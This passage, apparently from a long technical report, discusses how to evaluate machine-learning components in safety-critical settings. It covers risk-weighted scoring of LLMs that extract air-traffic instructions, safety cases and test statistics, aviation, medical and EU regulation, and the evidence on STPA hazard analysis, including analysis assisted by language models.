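| Follow-up study, geometric score for the whole transmission | (1.0 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1) / 1.3 | 0.24 |

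The Changi method allows one action per transmission, so its score here covers only the crossing, treated as a taxi instruction. The last row averages the crossing and the frequency change, using the follow-up study's weights of 1.0 and 0.3 respectively.

If the model had instead got only the word "ground" wrong, F1 would still be 0.80, but the geometric score for the whole transmission would be 0.82. Weighting therefore works as intended, because a wrong runway now lowers the score far more than a wrong name for the next controller. But a weighted ordinary average still gives the model about two thirds of the marks when it sends an aircraft across the wrong runway. Even the geometric score rises from 0.01 to 0.24 because the model got the frequency right, and the researchers wanted to rule out this sort of compensation.

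Controllers' judgements support the geometric version. When controllers rated how acceptable 200 of the models' outputs were, their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with the weighted average (0.59) or F1 (0.44).

### Results for the models

In the Changi study, Chang and colleagues tested 11 models without extra training. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest weighted score, 0.69, closely followed by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and Qwen3-14B had the lowest, 0.26. Although GPT-5.1 ranked third, it got every required detail right in 42% of transmissions, compared with 25% for Gemini 3 Flash.

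The next table gives the results of the follow-up study, which ran its untrained models in April 2026. Newer models may well do better.

| Model | Ordinary F1 | Weighted average | Geometric score | Instructions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36% |
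| Qwen-Plus | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.343 | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.255 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.515 | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, risk-weighted fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.686 | 58% |

Chang and colleagues describe the fall from F1 to the geometric score as a gap between semantic accuracy and safety, but the controllers' weights explain very little of the fall. For six of the eight untrained models, the weighted average is higher than F1. When the researchers gave every detail the same weight, no model's geometric score changed by more than 0.02. The scores fall because one missed detail ruins the score for the whole action. A team could learn much the same without a survey by counting the instructions that each model gets entirely right, which ranks the eight models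 in almost the same order.

The geometric score also penalises some harmless mistakes. The labels separate "turn left" from "heading two eight zero", and a model that puts both into one piece gets no credit for the heading. GPT-5.4 kept the numerical heading in a sensible place in 86 of 93 cases, but strict scoring counted many of these as misses. The constant in the formula also affects how individual errors score. In the paper's worked example, a missed frequency scores 0.148, but it would score 0.32 if the constant were 0.001. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that changing the constant left the models' scores the same.

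Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, raised Qwen3-8B's geometric score from 0.109 to 0.515 using 2,035 examples. A risk-weighted version, trained with extra weight on callsigns, runways, altitudes and headings, reached 0.686 and also had a better F1. It went through the data three times and the ordinary version only twice, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. Two other small models reached 0.648 and 0.697 with risk-weighted training, ahead of every untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher, at 0.707, with just rules and examples added to its prompt, but it got only 61% of instructions fully right.

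In the follow-up study's second task, a model compares an instruction with a pilot's readback and rates the danger. The researchers wrote 1,000 readbacks, 300 correct and 700 with errors such as a changed altitude or a dropped condition. Besides accuracy, they measured how often a model rated a readback as less dangerous than it was. GPT-4o-mini did this for 45.9% of the readbacks and Qwen-Plus for 4.9%, although the two had almost the same geometric score on the first task.

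Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of correct danger ratings from 24% to 94%, but also raised the share that were too low, the error most likely to let an accident happen, from 3.1% to 8.0%. Before fine-tuning, the model had presumably rated almost everything as dangerous. A correct readback cannot be rated too low, so the fine-tuned model underrated the danger of more than one in nine faulty readbacks.

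### What weighting leaves out

The controllers' weights are only relative ratings. In the sum for expected harm, they replace only the chance that an error causes harm and the severity of that harm. The frequency of each situation still comes from the test data.

Seven in ten readbacks in the readback task contain an error, a proportion that is useful for comparing kinds of error but nothing like that in real traffic. The model that best told right readbacks from wrong ones was 94.6% accurate. Suppose that one readback in 100 is wrong in practice and that the model makes mistakes at the same rate on right and wrong ones. Among 10,000 readbacks, it would catch about 95 of the 100 errors and raise about 535 false alarms. With more than five false alarms for every real error, controllers might soon start ignoring its alerts.

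The weights also don't reflect what the other parts of the system do. An error about an occupied runway counts the same as one about an empty runway, and a mistake the pilot would query counts the same as one nobody would notice. In the Changi study's one test of how parts interact, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the output of speech-recognition software instead of clean transcripts. Its score fell from 0.45 to at most 0.07, and it got no transmission fully right. Part of the drop may be due to formatting, if the software wrote "27" where the labels had "two seven", and recognisers trained on radio speech would probably do better. Still, adding the component that would come before the model in real use lowered the score more than any change of weights did.

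The score leaves out hazards that nobody listed. In the follow-up study, the geometric score covers only the actions the controller actually gave, so it does not change if a model invents a clearance to cross a runway, but an analyst using STPA would list such a clearance as a command that is unsafe when given. Neither study's weighted score depends on time. Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 15.9 seconds per transmission, during which an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 245 metres.

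*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) scores an object detector by how much its errors change the output of a motion planner. The planner runs twice on each scene, once with the objects that are really there and once with the objects the detector reports. The score measures how far apart the two resulting sets of path probabilities are. Missing a parked car across the street barely affects the score, while missing a pedestrian straight ahead affects it a lot.

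This metric does not need an expert to choose weights, and it can penalise the same error differently in different scenes. However, the complete car still has to be tested, because the metric depends on the planner and measures changes in the plan rather than harm. If the planner gives too little weight to pedestrians, missing one will hardly change the path, and the detector will score well. Stopping for a shadow may also change the plan as much as failing to stop for a person.

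### From loss scenarios to system tests

Analysts might write the following loss scenario for a hypothetical tool that listens to readbacks and alerts the controller to wrong ones. A controller tells a pilot to hold short of runway 27, and the pilot reads back "cross runway two seven". Another transmission partly covers the readback, so the tool does not alert the controller. The controller, who has come to rely on the tool, also misses the error, and the aircraft crosses in front of one that is landing.

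Engineers can turn the scenario into a test in four steps:

1. Set up the starting conditions, with a working controller in a tower simulator and an aircraft about to land.
2. Introduce the fault by playing the wrong readback with another voice over it.
3. Judge the result by the safety constraint, which is that the aircraft must stop before the runway.
4. Repeat the test with different accents, noise levels, amounts of traffic and lengths of experience with the tool.

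The third step makes this different from a test of the model. The system can pass even when the model fails, because the controller hears the mistake, or fail even when the model succeeds, because the alert comes after the aircraft has entered the runway.

Suppose the system passes every time. This supports only a limited claim about how often it would fail. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

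(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This rule gives the 15,000 clean approaches that the aircraft sign detector would have needed.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

If each trial were an hour of flight, the trials in the last row would take 1,000 aircraft about 340 years of continuous flying. Testing alone cannot support such a claim, so engineers also need evidence from the design, such as independent backups.

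The limit holds only for trials that resemble real use, and scenario tests are deliberately harder. If the tool passes 300 independent trials with overlapping voices, its failure rate in that condition is probably below 1%. If voices overlap in 5% of real readbacks, such failures affect at most 0.05% of all readbacks. The trials don't measure how the tool handles strong accents or a broken microphone. If they are run in a simulator, the limit applies only to performance in the simulator.

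Engineers can easily misuse the rule after a failure. If they repair the fault and rerun only the failed trial, they have one clean trial of the repaired system and 299 of an older version, not 300 of the repaired system. A strict tester would start again, although a very small repair may justify reusing some of the earlier results.

### A short safety case

A test result becomes useful for a decision about safety when someone explains what it supports. In a safety case, according to Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument gives the reason why the evidence supports the claim. A short case for the readback tool might look like this:

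| Part | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | At this airport, and with a controller listening, aircraft enter runways without clearance less often with the tool than without it | The claims below |
| Hazards | The analysis covers the ways the tool could contribute to such an entry | STPA records, checked by controllers from another airport |
| People | Controllers who use the tool still notice wrong readbacks themselves | Simulator trials in which the tool stays silent |
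| Tool | It alerts the controller within three seconds to at least 90% of readbacks with a wrong runway or callsign | 30 independent cases from real traffic, without a failure |
| Model | It recognises runways and callsigns in each condition listed for the airport | Recall by accent, noise level and runway |
| Operation | Staff will notice if any of the claims above stops being true | Regular samples of recordings, and a rule for switching the tool off |

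The argument has to connect the rows. Suppose controllers alone miss one wrong readback in 100 and the tool misses one in ten. If the misses are independent and the controllers stay as attentive as before, together they miss one in 1,000. If the controllers come to miss one in ten because they trust the tool, together they miss one in 100, the same as without the tool. If the controllers miss more than that, the tool makes the airport more dangerous. The claim about the controllers therefore matters as much as the claim about the model, and a better recall figure cannot replace it.

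Hawkins and colleagues limit an AMLAS safety case to the learned component. Its top claim is that the component meets its assigned safety requirements in the described environment. Separate arguments under this claim cover how developers built the component and how they put it into use. The case also states the assumption that the requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system has to justify. Without that system-level case, engineers could prove that a prescription score predicts diversion perfectly and still not know whether it prevents overdoses.

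### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can trace the safety case in both directions. Each hazard should lead to a requirement and then to a test result, and any hazard that doesn't is a gap. Each test result should also trace back to a hazard. If a developer reports an F1 of 0.95 for the readback tool but nobody can explain which hazard that result helps limit, it adds nothing to the case.

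The reviewer should then collect the assumptions and ask who checked each one and what would happen if it were false. In the readback case, one assumption is that controllers and the tool miss different errors. Radio interference could make both miss the same error, so the reviewer should look for trials with a poor signal. Someone also needs to be responsible for assumptions about the operating domain, so that if the airport opens a new runway, they know the tests did not include it.

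Several pieces of evidence may be less independent than they look. In the follow-up air traffic study, Chang and colleagues trained their readback models on examples with the same categories of artificial error as the test set. They kept the two sets separate, but a model that has learned to recognise artificial errors may do worse on the mistakes real pilots make. Chang and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to judge whether a system is ready for use. A second test set made by the same method would add little evidence compared with recordings of real wrong readbacks, labelled by people who had not worked on the tool.

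Finally, the reviewer should ask what happens after a change. Lee and colleagues point out that a traditional safety case stays largely settled until the next design change or certification, whereas the owner of a system built on another company's language model may not control when that model changes. The follow-up study has this problem on a small scale, because its researchers recorded the names and dates of the models they used online, but the providers may since have put different models behind those names. Lee and colleagues suggest linking the claims to live measurements, so that new results update the safety case. The problem is smaller for a network frozen and installed in an aircraft, though conditions around it can still shift.

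Monitoring works best when each measurement tests an assumption in the safety case. For the readback tool, staff could track the level of radio noise, the time each alert takes and how often controllers dismiss alerts. None of these reveals the wrong readbacks that everyone missed, so someone must also listen to a random sample of recordings. If one readback in 100 is wrong, finding 30 wrong ones means checking about 3,000 readbacks, or roughly ten hours of traffic as busy as Changi's. Finding 300 would take about 100 hours. The airport should decide in advance which result would make it switch the tool off, because a team used to a tool tends to find reasons to keep it.

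### What the rules ask in late 2026

Aviation has the most detailed proposals. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee presented a draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

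Under the draft, engineers must still assess the hazards of each function and set system-level requirements, which then guide the model's performance, its data and the development process. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. It also excludes functions whose failure would be severe enough to need an assurance level above C. It would cover a sign classifier used in a taxiing aircraft's emergency brake if the pilot can override the brake, but not the same classifier guiding an autonomous aircraft.

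According to the committee's slides, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Leveson would object to this as a general definition, but it is more defensible when the hazard assessment determines the threshold, as the draft requires. However, the draft leaves out human factors, for which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report, so a developer could meet the draft's requirements without showing that controllers still listen to readbacks.

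The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules as well as guidance. The second issue of its concept paper covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, it released a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation that may operate without a human present. The third issue might provide the guidance on model requirements that Pai says is missing, but it was a draft open for comment until 12 August.

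EASA published its first proposed specifications in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to comments on them, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for the UN's aviation agency, EASA says authorities should look for evidence in proportion to the risk, including evidence about the system's intended function, context of use, data, expected performance, human oversight, monitoring and management of changes. Of these, only the data and expected performance are mainly about the model.

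ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It builds on two older standards, one for faults in a car's electronics and software and the other for hazards that arise without any fault. Engineers who follow it derive the AI's requirements from the vehicle's, check that the data are good and complete enough, design measures to control failures, and support an argument about the safety of the whole vehicle. The specification is voluntary and does not set a pass mark for a pedestrian detector.

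For medical devices in the United States, the clearest guidance concerns updates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has finalised *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), though like other FDA guidance it does not bind manufacturers. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make to a model, how it will test them and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on the whole life of an AI device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026. The final version is on the FDA's B-list, which covers topics it will take up if it has the resources.

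The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout each system's life, control data quality, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. It sets no numerical limits. These duties apply to aviation indirectly, through its own regulations, and EASA wrote its proposed specifications in response to them.

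As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under European safety law. Until then, manufacturers of those products still have to meet the older safety rules, most of which predate the use of learned models in such products.

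## What hazard analysis finds, misses and costs

The aviation draft and the AI Act both call on developers to look for hazards or risks before anyone relies on a model. Researchers have published little evidence on whether this finds problems that metric-driven work would miss.

Most of that evidence comes from case studies. When analysts rediscover a fault that others have already described, they show that the method can lead to it, but they may have known where to look. A new fault is better evidence if someone confirms that it is real. But one case cannot show that a good developer would have missed the fault without the method. That requires comparing methods or teams, and very few studies do so.

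### Known faults and new ones

Jatho and colleagues mostly rediscovered known faults, such as the mismatch between the prescription score and its goal, and call the failures in the facial-recognition case well known. The analysis of the sepsis dosing policy is stronger evidence for the method, because the analysts listed sudden dose changes as a hazard and then found them in 35% of test patients. A doctor who read a few dozen of the policy's recommendations might also have noticed these changes.

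*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. Rismani did the analyses, and Dobbe and Moon reviewed them. For the sepsis system, she met the developers once and relied mainly on their published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15 participants. She drew three control diagrams for each system, covering development as well as use.

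| System | What the model does | A problem the analysis raised |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies | Estimates the chance of sepsis before clinicians suspect it | The data team could choose inputs that already reflect a clinician's suspicion |
| Artificial pancreas | Sets each patient's insulin dose without a person checking it | The pump may not release enough insulin at the right time |
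| Image generator for storyboards | Draws scenes from an artist's written prompts | The data scientists have no feedback loop with the analyst who sets safety requirements for the data |

The problem with the sepsis inputs is label leakage, as in Epic's original model, and a held-out test would not have revealed it. Rismani and colleagues present it as a mistake the data team could make, but do not report that the team made it. The developers wanted to warn clinicians before they suspected sepsis, so they may well have thought of the problem themselves. The pump fault is an ordinary equipment failure that FMEA would also find. No test score would show a problem like the missing feedback loop, though the study does not establish whether the missing loop led to bad images.

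Some of the hazards are about metrics. One hazard for the sepsis system is that the model misses its targets for accuracy, precision or recall. Hazard analysis and metric-driven optimisation would lead to the same test for that hazard.

Traditional STPA guidance mostly concerns deaths, injuries and damage, so the analysts turned to published lists of AI harms, regulations and work with affected communities to identify losses such as privacy or creativity. They also found it hard to draw a boundary around the model, because STPA needs a boundary within which somebody has control, and developers control the data and the architecture but not what the network learns from them. STPA's language of commands and feedback also fits poorly when people decide something together or influence one another informally.

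The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE, for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried a draft, and the researchers used their comments to make the wording clearer. This trial doesn't show that beginners find more hazards with the guideline than without it. The researchers' claims about the method's benefits, such as tracing each harm to someone who can prevent it, rest on reflections on their own analyses.

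### Two radiotherapy analyses

Hospitals have published fuller figures. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (Foote, McClatchy and colleagues, 2025) covers Ethos, a machine with a highly automated workflow that lets staff make a new treatment plan from a scan taken during the session. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) covers Radixact Synchrony, which tracks a tumour's movement and adjusts the beam to follow it. Both teams used STPA on the clinical workflow around the machine.

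| | Ethos | Radixact Synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Control actions | 119 | 21 |
| Unsafe control actions | 496 | 108 |
| Loss scenarios | 12 common causes, recorded 2,026 times | 595 |
| Chosen for follow-up | 239 unsafe control actions | 61 scenarios |
| Reason for choosing them | Existing checks might miss them | They interested the clinical team |

The number of unsafe control actions is a poor measure of how thorough an analysis is. Both teams found four or five per control action, but the Ethos team had a much higher total because it divided its workflow into almost six times as many control actions. Many of the unsafe control actions and scenarios also needed no new remedy. The Ethos team set aside 257 unsafe control actions because the hospital's existing checks would detect them, and the Synchrony clinicians rated 440 of the 595 scenarios uninteresting, often because current practice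 already dealt with them.

Most of the problems in the Ethos analysis came from how people used the system. The most common causes were distraction or forgetting (20%), rushing (17%) and poor training (16%). The hospital responded by requiring credentials for staff, holding a short team meeting before each treatment and having a second physicist review each session afterwards. Testing the planning software alone would not have led to these changes. Foote and colleagues could not measure whether the changes reduced errors, because the workflow changed while the study was still running.

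Hospital staff can adjust how the machine tracks a tumour, and the Synchrony analysis found several ways for a patient to be treated with unsuitable settings. One of the hospital's resulting actions was to test systematically how sensitive the tracking is to those settings. The hazard analysis identified a test worth doing, but the manufacturer's manual already listed a similar risk, so the finding was partly a rediscovery.

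### Overlap with failure modes and effects analysis

Other hospitals had already analysed Ethos with FMEA. Their conclusions overlap with those of Foote and colleagues, especially on the dangers of staff not reviewing all the information. The Foote study also cites an earlier radiotherapy comparison, which found that FMEA and STPA both lead to causal scenarios but will not necessarily give the same results.

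One FMEA team checked its list against a year of safety reports. Some of its concerns had turned out not to apply, and the reports included several failures it had not anticipated. By contrast, after more than 600 treatment sessions, the Foote team had seen only unsafe control actions that were already on its list, if any.

This comparison is only weak evidence in favour of STPA. The Foote team kept revising its analysis during the first year of treatments, so it wrote part of the list after seeing what happened. A list of 496 entries also covers a great deal, and a broadly worded entry can match an event that nobody foresaw. Even if the team had fixed the list in advance and the sessions were independent, 600 sessions without a surprise would be compatible with a rate of one surprise in every 200 sessions. The two teams also worked in different hospitals with different software around the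 machine.

### Comparisons between methods

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace. One analyst applied each method, and the researchers scored the results against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate (the share of the benchmark's risks that the analyst found) and the second-lowest false-alarm rate.

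Each method had a different analyst, so the result could reflect the analyst as much as the method. If the four methods were equally good and only the analysts differed, STPA would still have a one in four chance of coming first. The scoring also has a problem common in component metrics, because a hit rate is a form of recall and gives a trivial risk the same weight as a fatal one. If an analyst finds a real risk that the benchmark omits, it counts as a false alarm.

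*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, a 2022 study, compared STPA with two other systems-based methods. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. Reliability here means the same analyst gets similar results on a second attempt, and validity means agreement with a benchmark.

Neither comparison included a machine-learning team working from test scores, so they help show how STPA compares with other kinds of hazard analysis, but not whether it finds hazards that metric-driven work misses.

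### Is the method repeatable?

Jatho and colleagues call STPA "proven methodical, repeatable and effective" for systems that use machine learning. Their evidence for "repeatable" is weak, because only one team analysed each of the two cases, and four people, including the STPA expert, worked on both. The analysts had no access to the deployed systems, so they could not check their findings against how those systems behave in use.

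The team also says in a footnote that its members' expertise limits the results "much more so than a conventional safety analysis effort". It credits its sociologist with improving both analyses. Without a sociologist, it might have listed fewer social harms, and a pharmacist might have found problems that the team missed.

The claim is reasonable if it means that another team can follow the same steps and trace how the first team reached its conclusions. Claiming that the other team would find the same hazards would need much more evidence. The weak to moderate reliability in the 2022 study counts against this stronger claim, because the analysts were not fully consistent even with their own earlier judgements.

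Defenders can reply that several analysts should work on each system and combine their findings. Some evidence for this comes from a related method, Net-HARMS. Dallat, Salmon and Goode found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that it reached high validity when they pooled the participants' analyses. If three analysts each find half of the hazards independently, together they find 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. They find fewer if they tend to miss the same hazards, for example because none of them has worked on a hospital ward, and pooling also combines their false alarms.

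### Language models as assistants

Language models appeal partly because several analysts cost more than one. Hong and colleagues propose that a model guide developers through STPA and suggest entries at each step, while people make the important judgements. GPT-4o helped them list 20 stakeholder groups for their hiking chatbot, then generated hazards for all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars.

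The researchers say that without such an analysis they would not have anticipated some of these hazards, such as the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. A park ranger would probably have thought of both, but a small software team may not have access to one.

Other entries are less useful. One of the 50 merged hazards is the lack of a central dashboard, which by the standard of the *STPA Handbook* is a missing remedy rather than a hazard. Controls were explored for only three of the 50 hazards.

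Using a model to suggest hazards also shifts people's work from writing them to judging them. Reviewing the original 1,159 hazards at two minutes each would take about 39 hours. The researchers used the model to merge similar hazards under human supervision, which saves time but adds another step that could lose an important distinction. They warn that developers may rely too much on the model, and that people without safety training may produce a superficial analysis.

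Their paper argues a position and illustrates it, but does not test the model against safety experts. Other researchers have tried similar ideas. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) is a case study of STPA with ChatGPT. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis, because such a tool can create hazards of its own. For example, an engineer may stop looking for hazards once the tool has produced a long, plausible list.

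A fair test would give experts and beginners assisted by a language model the same description of a system, and have judges rate their lists of hazards without knowing who wrote them. The system's faults should not yet be public. A famous accident may be in the model's training data, in which case the model would be recalling the fault rather than finding it.

### Too many requirements

A long list of hazards leads to a long list of requirements, which someone has to prioritise. In *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric air taxis. Their STPA produced 432 requirements, or 202 after they merged duplicates.

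The analysts had already narrowed the scope to reach this number. They ranked unsafe control actions in five bands and derived requirements only for the top two. This saved work, but if they ranked a dangerous action too low, they never looked for its causes.

Experts then scored each requirement on four factors. The kind of remedy counted for 40% of the score, and removing the cause rated higher than training or warnings. Whether existing regulations covered the requirement counted for 30%, and the time and cost of meeting it counted for 15% each. The final priority also depended on the unsafe control action behind the requirement.

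To reduce subjectivity, Chen and colleagues recalculated the ranking many times with small random changes to the scores. Most of the example requirements kept roughly the same rank, but at least two moved by more than five places between two sets of simulations. The procedure shows which priorities are unstable, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share, so the result is not fully objective.

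Expert judgement also had a large effect earlier in the process. Two unsafe control actions both scored 160 for severity and the controller's influence. After the researchers included the experts' rankings, one scored 149 and the other zero.

The analysis was still useful to the regulator, as it contributed to an official publication that identifies more than 50 high-priority areas for new rules. But the team has tried its ranking method on only this case, and the study is about aircraft operations, not machine learning.

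### Likelihood, completeness and cost

The ranking problem arises partly because STPA gives no probabilities. Hindmarsh and colleagues see it as a limitation that the method doesn't consider how likely or how severe a scenario is. Their clinicians ranked scenarios by how interesting they found them, which depended partly on what had happened recently on the machine. A rare but fatal scenario could therefore easily rank below a common nuisance.

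Engineers can argue that STPA is meant to find scenarios, and that they can estimate frequencies afterwards. The aircraft sign detector shows that they can do this for a system with a neural network, although Pai's figures depend heavily on whether misses are independent. Leveson replies that engineers should enforce safety constraints without waiting for a probability. This makes sense when the remedy takes little time or money, but it does not help a hospital with time for only ten of 61 scenarios choose among them.

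Analysts also cannot prove that they have found every hazard. Even if the four types of unsafe control action are complete, analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves. Hindmarsh and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked scenarios. Metric-driven developers cannot prove completeness either, because they cannot show that a test set contains every situation the system will meet. The 600 radiotherapy sessions are the best evidence so far, though not strong evidence, that an analyst's list can be nearly complete in practice.

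Hindmarsh and colleagues think an experienced team would need 200 to 250 hours for an analysis like theirs, or five to six weeks of one person's work. That is about four hours for each of the 61 scenarios that the clinicians pursued. Their own analysis took longer because they were still learning the method and the software. Drawing the control structure and writing the scenarios took the most time.

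They suggest that analysts save time by leaving out losses that are merely undesirable. When the system changes, analysts can revise only the parts connected to the change, which worked well in this study. An outside team can also do much of the work remotely, as this one did, to take up less of clinicians' time. These suggestions rest on one team's experience, but they are practical and other hospitals could easily check them.

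A machine-learning team could instead spend those 250 hours correcting labels or studying errors. For some systems that might prevent more harm than hazard analysis, but none of these studies compared the two.

### Faults inside the model

Hazard analysis helps least with the internal workings of a trained model. Hindmarsh and colleagues treated the algorithms that track the tumour and deliver the beam as black boxes, because the manufacturer controls them. This is sensible for a hospital, but it meant the analysis could not find faults in those algorithms. An analyst can write "the system reports the wrong tumour position" without knowing which images cause the error.

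Metric-driven error analysis is well suited to finding those images. Defenders of hazard analysis reply that analysts can extend the method to decisions about data and training, or disturb the model and record when it fails. The delivery drone study offers some support, since the team used its safety constraint to identify flights that counted as successes even though the drone flew too close to a tree. But they found this by running the policy, so the example supports combining the two approaches more than using hazard analysis alone.

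### A comparison that would settle more

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests that AI companies start by having one or two people apply STPA to a single threat and compare their findings with those of the company's current methods. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough about STPA in a few weeks. A company would learn something about costs from such a pilot, but the comparison would be less reliable if the analysts already knew what the current methods had found.

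A stronger experiment would use independent teams. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) shows that this is feasible on a small scale. In it, 21 students used STPA, fault trees and FMEA to find software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It compared hazard analyses only with one another, so the stronger experiment would also need teams that work from metrics.

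Suppose the system is a sepsis alert in a simulated hospital. Before the teams start, an independent panel draws up a secret list of faults. Some are in the data or the model, such as wrong labels, and others are in the display, the staffing or the rule for sending alerts. A list made up mostly of wrong labels would favour the metric-driven teams, so both camps should help choose the types of fault, and the panel should report the results for each type separately.

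The organisers could then randomly assign 18 teams of similar experience to three groups of six. One group would do metric-driven work, one would do hazard analysis and one would divide its time between the two. Each team would get 225 hours and the same documents, data and access to clinicians. The total would be 4,050 hours, a little over two years of one person's work. The metric-driven teams could spend their hours on labelling, error analysis or retraining, as they would in practice.

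Judges who do not know which method a team used would count the faults it found and the false alarms it raised. Each team would also have to spend part of its budget on repairs, because finding a fault is only useful if someone repairs it. The organisers would then run every repaired system through the same simulated months and count the patients harmed. This would show whether finding more hazards leads to fewer patients being harmed.

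Using six teams per approach instead of one analyst would make luck a much less likely explanation for a difference in results. If the two approaches were equally good, all six hazard analysis teams would beat all six metric-driven teams in only one of 924 such experiments, on average. Confirming a smaller difference would require more teams.

A serious drawback of planted faults is that somebody has to think of them first. To test whether a method can find faults nobody expected, the panel could add an older system whose faults were discovered only after years of use, and recruit teams who have never heard of it.
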